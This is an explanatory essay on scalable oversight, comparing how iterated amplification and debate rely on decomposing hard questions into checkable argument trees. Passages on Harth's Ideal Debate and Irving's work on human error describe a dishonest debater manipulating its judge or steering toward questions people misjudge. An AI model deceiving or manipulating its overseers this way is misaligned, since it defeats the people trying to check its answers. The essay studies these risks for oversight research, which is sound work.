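# Does debate need weaker decomposability assumptions than iterated amplification?

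## How iterated amplification and debate train a model

Iterated amplification and debate are proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers a person cannot judge directly. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions with help from several copies of the model, and the process repeats with the improved model. In debate, two models play a zero-sum game in which each tries to convince a human judge.

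Training a model requires a signal that separates good output from bad. The rules of Go provide one, and a person can provide one for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Its running example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model trained to imitate human judgments would learn choices that may be far from the best available, while a model trained on actual results would have to wait about ten years for each data point. Designers usually substitute a measure that is available sooner, such as reported user satisfaction, but a model that gets very good at raising reported satisfaction may do it by manipulating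 users.

The difficulty is less hypothetical now than it was in 2018. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) start with an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many small decisions that each have several defensible answers. It also has to follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished work. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as evaluating and steering a more capable system with far fewer resources, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning.

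Amplification and debate both break a hard question into parts that a person can handle. Debate may need weaker assumptions about decomposability than amplification does, because its judge checks only one disputed line of argument and the debaters choose how to split the question.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification uses a human expert H and a model X. H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, so H asks a copy of X a subquestion that would help. After seeing the answer, H asks another subquestion, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. H then answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this combination of one human and several copies of the model.

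X then trains to predict the team's final answer from the original question, without the subquestions in between, so that a single copy of X learns to do in one step what H and the copies did in several. H then has better assistants, so the team can answer slightly harder questions, and X trains on those.

X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to imitate those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of somewhat harder questions, and as this repeats, X learns to answer a wider range of questions. The copies of X don't have to work together efficiently. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one working alone, the team's answers are still worth learning from.

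One of the toy tasks shows how X learns harder questions by building on easier ones. The model sees a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items and has to say where a given item ends up after k shuffles, for k up to 63. H splits the question by halving k. It asks where the item lands after half the shuffles, then where an item starting from that position lands after the other half, with one extra shuffle if k is odd. For two or three shuffles, H can look up the answers to these smaller questions without help from X. Once X has learned to answer those cases, H and X together can handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on. A hand-written program played the part of H, so the experiment demonstrates the training loop but gives no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

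Having a human answer every training question would cost far too much, so another model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses which subquestion to ask next and what final answer to give after receiving the subanswers. Four processes then run at the same time.

1. H answers some questions with help from X, and the system records each choice H makes.
2. H′ trains on those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with help from X, answers a much larger number of questions.
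4. X trains on the answers from step 3.

H has to keep providing examples after the first batch because X keeps changing. The subanswers H′ receives late in training differ from the early ones, so H′ needs new examples of how H responds to them. This is practical because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should be much easier than learning to solve the whole task. On the shuffling task, the hand-written H had to supply about 7,000 decisions' worth of queries over the whole run, while ordinary supervised learning on the toy tasks took tens of millions of correct answers.

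With the transit system, H might begin by asking for a comparison of the two designs' usefulness, a comparison of their total cost, and a search of each design for risks that deserve a closer look. Each of these requests splits again. Comparing cost involves estimating construction, maintenance, and non-financial costs such as disruption to the city, and deciding how to weigh present costs against future ones. Estimating construction cost involves finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. Comparing usefulness involves forecasting ridership, which involves measuring how people use transit today and correcting for measurement errors.

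H has to combine these pieces into an answer, which takes value judgments as well as facts, such as how much extra delay for one neighbourhood is worth a cheaper line. There is no outside measure of a good answer, so the only standard in the system is how H combines the pieces. The hope is that X learns H's values along with the skill of combining them.

If every step of imitation worked perfectly, X would end up imitating an imaginary organisation called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano described HCH in 2016 and reposted the description on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a person named Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

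Readers of the post asked how this ever stops. It stops if Hugh answers the questions that are easy enough and splits only the rest into smaller ones. If he passes each question along unchanged, it never stops and nobody does any work. One commenter asked for the hardest problem that a limited version could solve, with ten levels of people, ten questions per person and one day of thinking each, or about 1.1 billion person-days in total. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

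A trained model can fall well short of HCH, which is an ideal. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess. An unlimited HCH could play perfectly by having its members explore every possible continuation, but no model trained by amplification could do the same, because it has to compress all that work into a quick answer. Amplification improves the model only where the model can learn a faster way to reach the team's answer.

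### Debate

Debate dispenses with the team. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the basic game as follows.

1. Both models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each model trains to maximise its chance of winning.

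The judge follows simple instructions, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The two debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the debate is no longer needed, so the system gives its answer and stops at step 2.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side can't think of anything to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a good reason to stop, since the judge might have felt quite certain about Bali before hearing about the passport.

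A debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had no answer to the point about the passport and recommended Hawaii instead, she would lose even if Hawaii were a good choice, because switching counts as admitting that she can't defend Alaska against Bali. This rule keeps the debate short, since the debaters follow a single line of disagreement down to something the judge can settle instead of listing every consideration that bears on the choice.

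Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If it is true, a model that lies will tend to lose to a copy of itself that points out the lie, and training will push both debaters toward honesty. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP that we should believe the winner of a single debate only if the loser played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. Trust is supposed to come from many rounds of training on the verdicts, rather than from any one verdict.

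Human time is the bottleneck in debate, as it is in amplification, and the solution is similar. Another model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and scores most of the debates. Irving and colleagues expect this model to need less data than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Models can now debate in ordinary language, which they could not do in 2018. Researchers now use debate in reward labelling, where a judge's verdict on an answer becomes the training reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge assesses a stronger model's answer after seeing a critic's argument about it.

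### The argument tree

Iterated amplification and debate are easier to compare when both are described in terms of decomposition. A decomposition is a set of subquestions or subclaims whose answers together settle a question, including the claim that they do settle it. That last claim is easy to forget. A planner could assess usefulness, cost and risk correctly and still choose the wrong transit design because the list left out something else that mattered.

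Decomposing a question into parts, then decomposing those parts in turn, produces an argument tree with the original question at the top. A statement at the bottom that isn't split further is a leaf, and ideally a human can check it directly. A path runs from the original question down to a single leaf. In the transit example, a path might run from "which design is better?" to total cost, to construction cost, to comparable projects, and end at what one rail line cost to build.

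Li and colleagues formalize this picture. Each question splits into q parts, and a simple agreed rule combines the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole, such as requiring that every part be true, or that a majority be. After d levels of splitting, the tree ends in qᵈ leaves, each of which human judgment can settle with a single query. With ten parts per question and six levels, the tree has a million leaves, but any one path through it is only six steps long.

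Amplification trains on this tree a small piece at a time. Each training example covers a question and the subquestions just below it. H or H′ chooses the subquestions, and X answers them without breaking them down further. Over many rounds, these pieces add up to an imitation of the whole tree, but the finished model doesn't contain the tree and may reach its answers in a very different way. A debate follows a single path down a tree of claims that support one debater's answer. The other debater picks a claim to attack, and they continue down from there until they reach a leaf that the judge can check.

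On AXRP, Barnes distinguishes two kinds of tree that are easy to confuse. The game tree, which Irving and colleagues draw, contains every statement either debater could make at each turn. The argument tree contains the claims that support one answer. A debate traces a path through both, but debate shares only the argument tree with amplification. The factored cognition hypothesis is the hope that hard questions break down into argument trees, and its exact form differs between the two schemes.

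### P, NP and PSPACE

Much of the theory about both schemes uses three classes of yes-or-no problems from computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

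In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed list by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Whether P and NP are different was still an open problem in December 2026.

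Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes P, NP and PSPACE as an analogy for kinds of supervision, with a polynomial-time program in place of the human judge. A judge who answers alone can handle problems in P, one who checks a single model's answer and any evidence it offers can handle NP, and one who watches two perfect debaters exchange a polynomial number of statements can handle all of PSPACE. Amplification also reaches PSPACE, because the class can be defined by recursion in which answering a question involves answering subquestions, to a polynomial depth. The result for debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no trained model has.

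## What it means for a task to be decomposable

Researchers often call a task decomposable without specifying who has to decompose it. LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* page describes reasoning that splits into "many small and mostly independent tasks". *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* adds that the parts should be easier than the whole, and that the answer to the whole should follow from the answers to the parts. Neither specifies who chooses the parts or who answers them, and amplification and debate differ on both.

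In an example from Christiano, a person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and has a model that can't answer. The person instead asks the model two separate questions, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water and how much sugar does, and gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person concludes that sugar is more soluble.

This worked because three conditions held. The existence condition is that the question has a correct argument tree whose leaves a human can check. Here the tree consists of the two quantities and the claim that the substance with the larger quantity is more soluble.

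The finding condition is that whoever chooses the decompositions can find that tree. The person had to think to ask for quantities. Asking which substance has the stronger taste would have produced a true answer but no progress.

The answerability condition requires that the model can answer the subquestions the chosen decomposition produces. If the model hadn't known the two solubility figures, the person would have had a good decomposition but no answer. Another decomposition might still have worked, because a model that has never seen a solubility table may know that syrup can be two-thirds sugar by weight, while the strongest brine is only about a quarter salt. Answerability therefore depends on the decomposition as well as the model.

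The existence condition can seem to hold almost automatically. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a reason based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which a simple standard computer can reproduce any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and an AI system's process for reaching an answer are both computations, so it should be possible to rewrite that process as steps that a human could judge, with only a polynomial increase in length.

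But a polynomially longer version can still be far too long. If it takes the square of the original number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a similar gap for human experts. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident of a claim, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may trust a concept because it has worked in hundreds of past cases, without being able to derive it from simpler principles. Whether a tree exists for such a question depends partly on how large a tree we allow.

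### Harth's model

Rafael Harth published a formal model of decomposition in a sequence of LessWrong posts that began in November 2020. The model starts with one human and the set of statements that this human might consider. Each statement has a difficulty, a positive number that measures how hard it is for this human to verify that the statement is true. The human can verify statements with difficulty up to some limit L.

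A statement's difficulty is how hard it is to verify, and verifying a statement can be much harder than understanding it. For example, most people can understand the claim that any finite collection of prime numbers leaves out at least one prime, but someone who has never seen the proof may have no idea how to verify it.

An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements s₁, …, sₙ, plus the statement that s₁, …, sₙ together imply s. Harth calls this last item the implication statement. Because the list includes it, s follows trivially from the full list, so anyone who rejects s has to reject something on the list.

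Harth uses these pieces to define Ideal Debate, which idealises debate as HCH idealises amplification. Only one debater, the proposer, defends an answer, while the challenger looks for the weakest point.

1. The proposer answers the question and gives an explanation of the answer.
2. The challenger points to one statement in the explanation.
3. The proposer either explains that statement, in which case the challenger picks again from the new explanation, or ends the debate.
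4. Once the debate ends, the judge tries to verify the last statement that the challenger picked. If the judge succeeds, the proposer wins. Otherwise the challenger wins, even if the judge is 80% confident that the statement is true.

The proposer must end the debate after a finite number of steps. The judge is an ordinary human, while both debaters have unlimited ability.

Harth illustrates the game with the proof that there are infinitely many primes. A debate about it could begin with the proposer giving this explanation:

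- (a) Any finite collection of primes leaves out at least one prime.
- (b) Claim (a) implies that there are infinitely many primes.

The challenger picks (a). The proposer multiplies together all the primes in the collection, adds 1, and calls the result N. The explanation of (a) is then:

- (c) N has at least one prime factor.
- (d) No prime in the collection divides N.
- (e) Claims (c) and (d) imply claim (a).

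The challenger picks (d), and the proposer ends the debate by pointing out that N is one more than a multiple of every prime in the collection, so dividing it by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. The judge can verify that, so the proposer wins without the judge ever having to think about (c).

Claims (b) and (e) are implication statements, and the challenger could have picked either. If the challenger had picked (e), the proposer would have explained that N's prime factor divides N but no prime in the collection does, so the factor must lie outside the collection.

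Harth thinks it would be a mistake to give the challenger a special move for objecting that a conclusion doesn't follow, because there is no sharp line between an implication and any other claim. The existence of infinitely many primes follows from the axioms of set theory, so in a sense the whole debate is about what follows from those axioms, even though (a), (c) and (d) read like ordinary facts. Empirical claims are often inferences too. A cost estimate for a new rail line is inferred from what comparable lines cost, and someone who disputes the estimate may accept all the figures behind it.

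Treating implications as claims makes the existence condition more demanding. If a proposer compared the two transit designs only on usefulness, cost and risk, the challenger could pick the claim that these three assessments are enough to decide between the designs. The existence condition holds only if the judge can verify that claim as well as the assessments themselves, perhaps after several more levels of explanation.

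Suppose the proposer is honest and decides in advance how to explain each statement the challenger might pick. These decisions make up an argument tree T. The challenger will choose the path p through T whose last statement has the greatest difficulty, written d(p). The proposer knows this and chooses the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible. The honest answer wins if

min over trees T of ( max over paths p in T of d(p) ) ≤ L.

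Harth also builds this condition from the bottom up, without referring to the debaters. The construction starts by collecting every statement that the judge can verify directly. Each later stage adds every statement that has an explanation made entirely of statements already collected. Harth proves that an honest proposer can win on a question exactly when the correct answer enters the collection at some stage.

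The theorem covers only honest proposers. For dishonest ones, Harth assumes that every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement. A challenger of unlimited ability can then point to a false statement at every step, so the judge always ends up having to check a false statement. The proposer wins only if that statement looks simple and obviously true.

Harth has conflicting intuitions about how safe this is. Finding a false statement that looks obviously true seems very hard, but the proposer may be far more intelligent than the judge. The proposer also decides when the debate ends, and could use its statements to manipulate the judge rather than argue. Harth strongly suspects that running Ideal Debate exactly as written would be a disaster.

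### Two factored cognition hypotheses

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated a separate factored cognition hypothesis for each scheme in his summary of Harth's sequence. The debate hypothesis is that the correct answer to every question has an argument tree in which the judge can verify every leaf. The amplification hypothesis is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question.

The debate hypothesis is the existence condition applied to every question. The amplification hypothesis is much less informative, because it only restates what it would mean for amplification to succeed. Harth tried to find a version with more structure and gave up. In Ideal Debate, the human acts only once, at the end, so a single number can represent the human's ability. In HCH, humans choose every decomposition and combine every set of answers, so a model that leaves out their thinking has almost nothing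 left to describe.

A good tree can exist without HCH finding it. Harth compares an honest debater to a professor who already knows the answer and is choosing the cleanest way to demonstrate it. A member of HCH is more like a student who asks subquestions to try to work the answer out. The professor and the student would probably split a question such as 987 × 123 in the same way, but probably not the question about primes. The professor goes straight to claim (a), but a student who has never seen the proof has little reason to ask whether every finite collection of primes leaves one out.

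The two hypotheses are easily conflated. Barnes and Christiano suggest that much of what a model knows may be supported by a long argument in which a human could understand each step. In a footnote, they call this the factored cognition hypothesis and describe it as roughly equivalent to the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. The two claims are nearly equivalent if HCH is large enough to try every possible decomposition. Harth excludes such brute force, though Shah thinks a sufficiently large HCH might partly rely on it.

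The reverse implication is more plausible. If HCH returns a correct answer and each member had good grounds for the answer they gave, the record of their questions and answers is an argument tree. It is probably much larger and clumsier than the professor's, but its leaves are steps that a human took unaided. Except where HCH is correct through lucky guesses, then, amplification's hypothesis includes debate's and adds the finding condition.

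Shah isolates this addition by imagining a decomposition oracle that tells each member of HCH the right way to split their question. HCH with such an oracle would be similar to Ideal Debate. Members would still have to answer the leaf questions and combine the results, but they wouldn't have to search for a decomposition.

Such an oracle would supply a large part of the solution. The student has most of the proof once told to ask whether every finite collection of primes leaves one out. In debate, the debaters have to provide this help themselves.

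Harth's definitions make that look easier than it is, because they assume debaters with unlimited ability. A proposer who can search through every possible explanation automatically satisfies the finding condition, and also knows the answer to every subquestion. The members of HCH are ordinary people, so part of debate's apparent advantage comes from comparing unlimited debaters with limited humans. Harth acknowledges that his theorem fails for weaker debaters. A weaker proposer may miss the best explanation, and a weaker challenger may miss the flaw in a bad one.

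The same idealisation hides the answerability condition. In HCH, whether a subquestion gets an answer depends on whether the people further down the tree can decompose it, but a trained model has to answer straight away. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents this limit by letting the AI system reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to a query. It also assumes that the system can answer every query the human can, plus some that the human can't. A decomposition satisfies the answerability condition if the system answers yes or no to every query in it, and a reasonable-looking decomposition can easily fail to meet it.

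Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification also needs a training set that covers every subquestion that comes up along the way, as well as the questions people care about. For their toy tasks, they chose the mix of questions so that each subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing in training. For real tasks, they leave the choice to the system's designer.

### An easy explanation that nobody finds

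Harth asks readers to construct a case in which a simple explanation exists but a member of HCH will probably miss it. The member may try 100 explanations, drawn at random, and succeeds if the statements in one of them have a total difficulty of at most 100.

Suppose the correct answer has 10,000 possible explanations, each consisting of one reason and the statement that this reason implies the answer. In one explanation, the reason and the statement each have a difficulty of 1, for a total of 2. In each of the other 9,999, the reason has a difficulty of 10¹⁰⁰, which makes it far too difficult to resolve. The member has a 100 in 10,000, or 1%, chance of drawing the easy explanation.

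In Ideal Debate, the proposer looks through all 10,000 explanations and presents the easy one. The judge can verify both the reason and the implication statement, so the proposer wins whichever one the challenger points to. A decomposition oracle would raise the HCH member's chance from 1% to 100%, because the member could handle the easy explanation once someone pointed it out.

With a million possible explanations, the member's chance falls to 0.01%, but the debate is no harder to judge. The chance also falls when a question needs several such discoveries. If three levels of the tree each require one, with a 1% chance each time, the chance of making all three is one in a million.

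HCH could use more people. If a hundred members divided the 10,000 explanations between them, they would be certain to find the easy one. This is brute force on a small scale, and the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of explanations.

The difficulties in this example are arbitrary, as Harth says, so it shows only that one hypothesis can hold without the other, not how often this happens. People also search better than randomly. They notice when a line of inquiry seems promising, and an unsuccessful attempt often suggests a better one, whereas in the example the other 9,999 explanations offer no clues. Mathematical proof is the best evidence that the gap is real, since a student can often follow in minutes a proof that took experts years to find. Even so, Harth doesn't claim to know whether a very large HCH would eventually find such proofs.

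### Subanswers that only need to help

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X, the agent being trained, so that together they do better than one copy alone. This requires much less than a complete argument tree, because the answers to subquestions only have to help "at all", not settle the original question.

In the transit example, a final copy of X could read the subanswers about cost and ridership and then make an overall judgment. The subquestions may leave gaps and the judgment may be imperfect, but it only has to be better than the judgment of a copy that never saw the subanswers.

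In one of the toy tasks, simplified here, X receives a network of up to 64 points joined by one-way links and has to name the first step on the shortest route between two of them. The hand-written program that plays the human gets one suggestion from X, then gets a second by querying X again or picking a neighbouring point at random. If only one of the two is a legal first step, the program keeps that one. If both are legal, it queries X about distances and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. The chosen step is more likely to be right than X's first suggestion, but this process doesn't prove it correct. X then trains on these improved answers.

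Christiano and colleagues give several reasons to expect that people can coordinate copies of X usefully on real tasks. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to split into pieces that run at the same time. Each copy trains only to answer the question it receives, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations do have those problems, yet they often do far better than individuals. Their success is reasonable evidence that people can find useful ways to divide work, but weaker evidence about amplification, because members of an organisation can spend years learning a job and picking up unwritten context.

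The assumption that subanswers help at all is weak for a single round of training. But amplification needs many rounds, and the improvements have to keep accumulating until X can answer the questions people care about. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number measures how good X is. If every round improves it by 10%, X is almost eleven times as good after 25 rounds. If the first round adds 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, X never gets more than about 22% better. The assumption holds in both cases, because the subanswers help in every round, but X improves without limit only in the first.

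Each round also has to improve X overall, even though X ends up somewhat worse than the team it imitates. If the team is 10% better than X and imitation loses 10%, the new X is slightly worse than the old one (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes a net gain in every round as part of how the scheme is supposed to work, and illustrates it with made-up performance figures.

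Errors in the subanswers can also accumulate. In the shuffling task, Christiano and colleagues found that the team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right. Suppose that each answer depends on two answers from the level below, that it is wrong if either of them is wrong, and that errors are independent. Accuracy of 99% at the bottom would then fall to 98% one level up, 85% after four levels and 53% after six.

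X learned the toy tasks despite these losses. The program playing the human was partly protected against errors because it returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A person working on a real question would have to notice such problems without a fixed rule.

Progress can also stop at a definite point when possible models divide into a weaker group and a stronger group, and no amount of help from the weaker models produces anything as good as a model in the stronger group. Christiano calls such a division an obstruction.

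In an artificial example he gives, a person listens to a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and then responds "yes" or "no" according to a rule in their brain that nobody can write down. If each copy of this person works for one day, a copy can hear at most 86,400 digits, so no team of copies, however large, can work out the response to a longer string. Nothing of value is lost if the responses are arbitrary, but it would be more serious if they contained knowledge needed to make good predictions.

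For a single round, requiring that decomposition "help at all" is therefore weaker than requiring a complete argument tree. But answering a particular hard question requires decomposition to help at every level of difficulty leading up to it, with gains large enough to persist after imitation. According to the guide, progress might stop if decomposition fails at any one of those levels. Requiring it to succeed at all of them is nearly as strong as assuming that HCH returns the correct answer.

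It also isn't simply stronger or weaker than debate's existence condition. In Harth's toy case, an easily checked explanation exists, but looking at the wrong explanations doesn't help at all. The reverse could happen with the transit designs, where subanswers about cost and ridership might raise a planner's confidence in one design from 60% to 80%. That would be a real improvement worth training on, but in Ideal Debate, a judge who is 80% confident at the end rules against the proposer. The proposer could claim only that the evidence favours that design, but would then need an explanation of this claim that the judge could verify.

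## Checking one path and needing the whole tree

In slides for the machine learning conference ICML, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a debate in which two debaters understand the full tree of relevant information and a human judge verifies just one path down it. Every path still has to end somewhere a human can check, and a small counting game shows why.

### Counting the primes below 16

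Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes lie below some limit. Alice states a total, then splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

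Take the sixteen numbers from 0 to 15. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. The debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's lower half | Alice's upper half | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 0–7: 4 | 8–15: 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 8–11: 1 | 12–15: 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 12–13: 1 | 14–15: 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14: 0 | 15: 1 | 0 and 0 |

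Bob picks the upper half each time. After four splits, the judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. The judge has done four small additions and one primality test. The full tree has 16 leaves, so checking them all would have taken 16 primality tests.

Alice can't escape by putting her mistake somewhere else. The true counts for the two halves add up to 6 and hers add up to 7, so at least one of hers is false. The same is true at every later split. If Bob picks a false count each time, the dispute ends at a single number that Alice has wrongly called prime or composite.

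The saving grows quickly with the size of the range. A claim about all numbers below 2²⁰⁰ has about 10⁶⁰ leaves, but a debate reaches a single leaf in 200 splits. The same halving works for a long chain of steps. If Alice claims to know the state of a deterministic simulation after a million steps, she also gives its state at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single step.

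### Why one path is evidence about the whole tree

Now suppose Alice claims the correct total of 6 and gives correct counts all the way down, so Bob has no false count to pick. He follows a path to 11, and the judge confirms that 11 is prime. That fact alone is very weak evidence about how many primes there are below 16. It is informative because Bob wanted to win and could have gone to any of the 16 leaves. If Alice had made a mistake anywhere, he would have gone there instead.

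On AXRP, Barnes describes one debater who has a tree in their head and another who searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, we can be confident about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible games, but one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

The judge does the same check however good Bob is at finding flaws, but the strength of the evidence depends on how reliably he finds them. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's tree is sound and a 50% chance that exactly one of its 16 leaves is wrong. If Bob always finds a flaw when there is one, a sound leaf at the end of the debate makes the judge certain that the tree is sound. If he finds it only half the time, the judge should be 67% confident. If he picks leaves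 at random, the judge should be only 52% confident.

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument has a flaw without being able to find it. Searching the full tree could take Bob, the opponent, about qᵈ steps in the notation of Li and colleagues, so the search can be impossible for him even when the judge has to check only a short path.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how far a single model can get without an opponent. They worry that debate relies on having two models with the same computational abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. One of their solutions is to spot-check the human judgments behind an answer, which works if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgments were wrong.

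An exact count of primes doesn't have this property, because one wrong leaf turns 6 into 7. Without Bob, the judge would have to test all 16 numbers to be sure of the count. A debate can handle it with a single test because Bob can go straight to the mistake. By contrast, the claim that fewer than half of the numbers are prime would still come out right if any one leaf were wrong.

A transcript can still be unconvincing when read on its own. As Barnes puts it, a judge can see that the answer is correct only by assuming that all the unchallenged answers were correct too. In the debate over Alice's claim of 7, the judge never checked her counts for 0–7, 8–11, 12–13 or 14. Catching Alice on 15 shows that her argument contained a mistake, but to get the true total of 6, the judge has to assume that the other four counts are right (4 + 1 + 1 + 0) and add nothing for 15.

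Bob may also leave a false count unchallenged, because he needs only one mistake to win. If Alice had split her 7 into 6 and 1, both counts would have been false, but Bob would have attacked only one. Irving and colleagues want the rules to work this way because a debate can follow a single path through a large tree only if refuting one point is enough to win. We learn something about every branch when Alice survives against a perfect opponent, but only that at least one branch was bad when she loses.

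### Every branch open to challenge

This reasoning works only if Bob could have chosen any branch and the judge could have settled the dispute at the end of it. Suppose the judge can test every number except 12. Alice could then claim there are seven primes by counting 12 as one of them. Bob would challenge her on 12, and the judge wouldn't know who was right.

If the judge gives Alice the benefit of the doubt, she wins with a false total. If the judge rules against her, an honest Alice who claims 6 can also lose, because Bob can take her to 12 just as easily. A single uncheckable leaf ruins the game even though any one debate visits only one leaf. Harth's condition for an honest win therefore depends on the hardest path in the tree, rather than on the path the debate takes.

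The vacation debate has the same requirement. Irving and colleagues note that if the judge can rank any pair of destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Alice names a place and Bob wins by naming a better one. With 1,000 possible destinations, the judge makes one comparison, but Alice can safely answer "Alaska" only if the judge can compare it correctly with each of the other 999.

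The requirement applies to the tree Alice puts forward, not to every possible argument. Similarly, a Go player with a winning plan needs a good answer to each of her opponent's replies, but she doesn't need to know what would have happened if she had played differently. If one way of supporting an answer leads to claims the judge can't check, Alice can look for another.

Sometimes a debate can't settle the question, and then the best outcome may be for a debater to admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this, but only when the debater can justify it. For example, if the question is who wins a long game and the debate allows only 100 moves, Alice can say that the game will go on too long to settle. She then tries to prolong the game while Bob tries to finish it. If Bob can't win within 100 moves, Alice has justified her claim. The judge avoids a wrong answer but still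 doesn't know who wins the full game.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes the dependence on the full tree explicit. He starts with a large computation, typically a tree with human judgments at the leaves, that would give a safe answer if run in full. It is too large for that, so debate lets us skip most of the steps, but the skipped steps must still be ones that would have come out right.

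Human error makes this harder. If people misjudge 1% of the leaves in a tree with a million leaves, they get 10,000 wrong, and a dishonest debater needs to reach only one of those. Irving warns that trained debaters may steer toward unusual questions that people often get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions offers little reassurance.

One remedy he considers is to let Bob overrule the human's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds if that many answers are wrong. This protects the judge by adding the requirement that the tree have enough redundancy to tolerate wrong leaves.

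In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving suggested that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing".

Counting primes is also an unusually favourable case because the parts combine by addition, so if the total is wrong, some leaf must be wrong. Irving and colleagues doubt that every kind of evidence has this property. Suppose a simulation includes 1,000 coin tosses, and Alice reports that every one came up heads. Bob can challenge any toss, but one coin landing heads is not suspicious. The report is absurd only as a whole, so following a path to a single toss can't expose it.

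They leave random simulation as an open problem. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the other side has overstated it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such debates. Besides having checkable leaves, the tree has to connect them to the conclusion so that a false conclusion produces a false statement Bob can point to, either at a leaf or in the claim that the parts settle the whole.

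### What the human sees in amplification

Amplification doesn't show a human the whole tree either. To count the primes from 0 to 15, H could ask one copy of X for the count from 0 to 7, ask another for the count from 8 to 15, and add the answers. X then trains on the sum. Questions about smaller ranges appear in other training examples.

In this example, H sees two subanswers at a time, while the debate judge follows four splits and then checks a leaf. Amplification therefore gives a human less to look at in one sitting. Over all of training, though, both schemes use a model that imitates the human for most of this work.

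Debate is easier than HCH for researchers to try out with people, though this doesn't make any more questions decomposable. Barnes points out that acting out an HCH tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, because the people at different nodes aren't supposed to share context. A debate about the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

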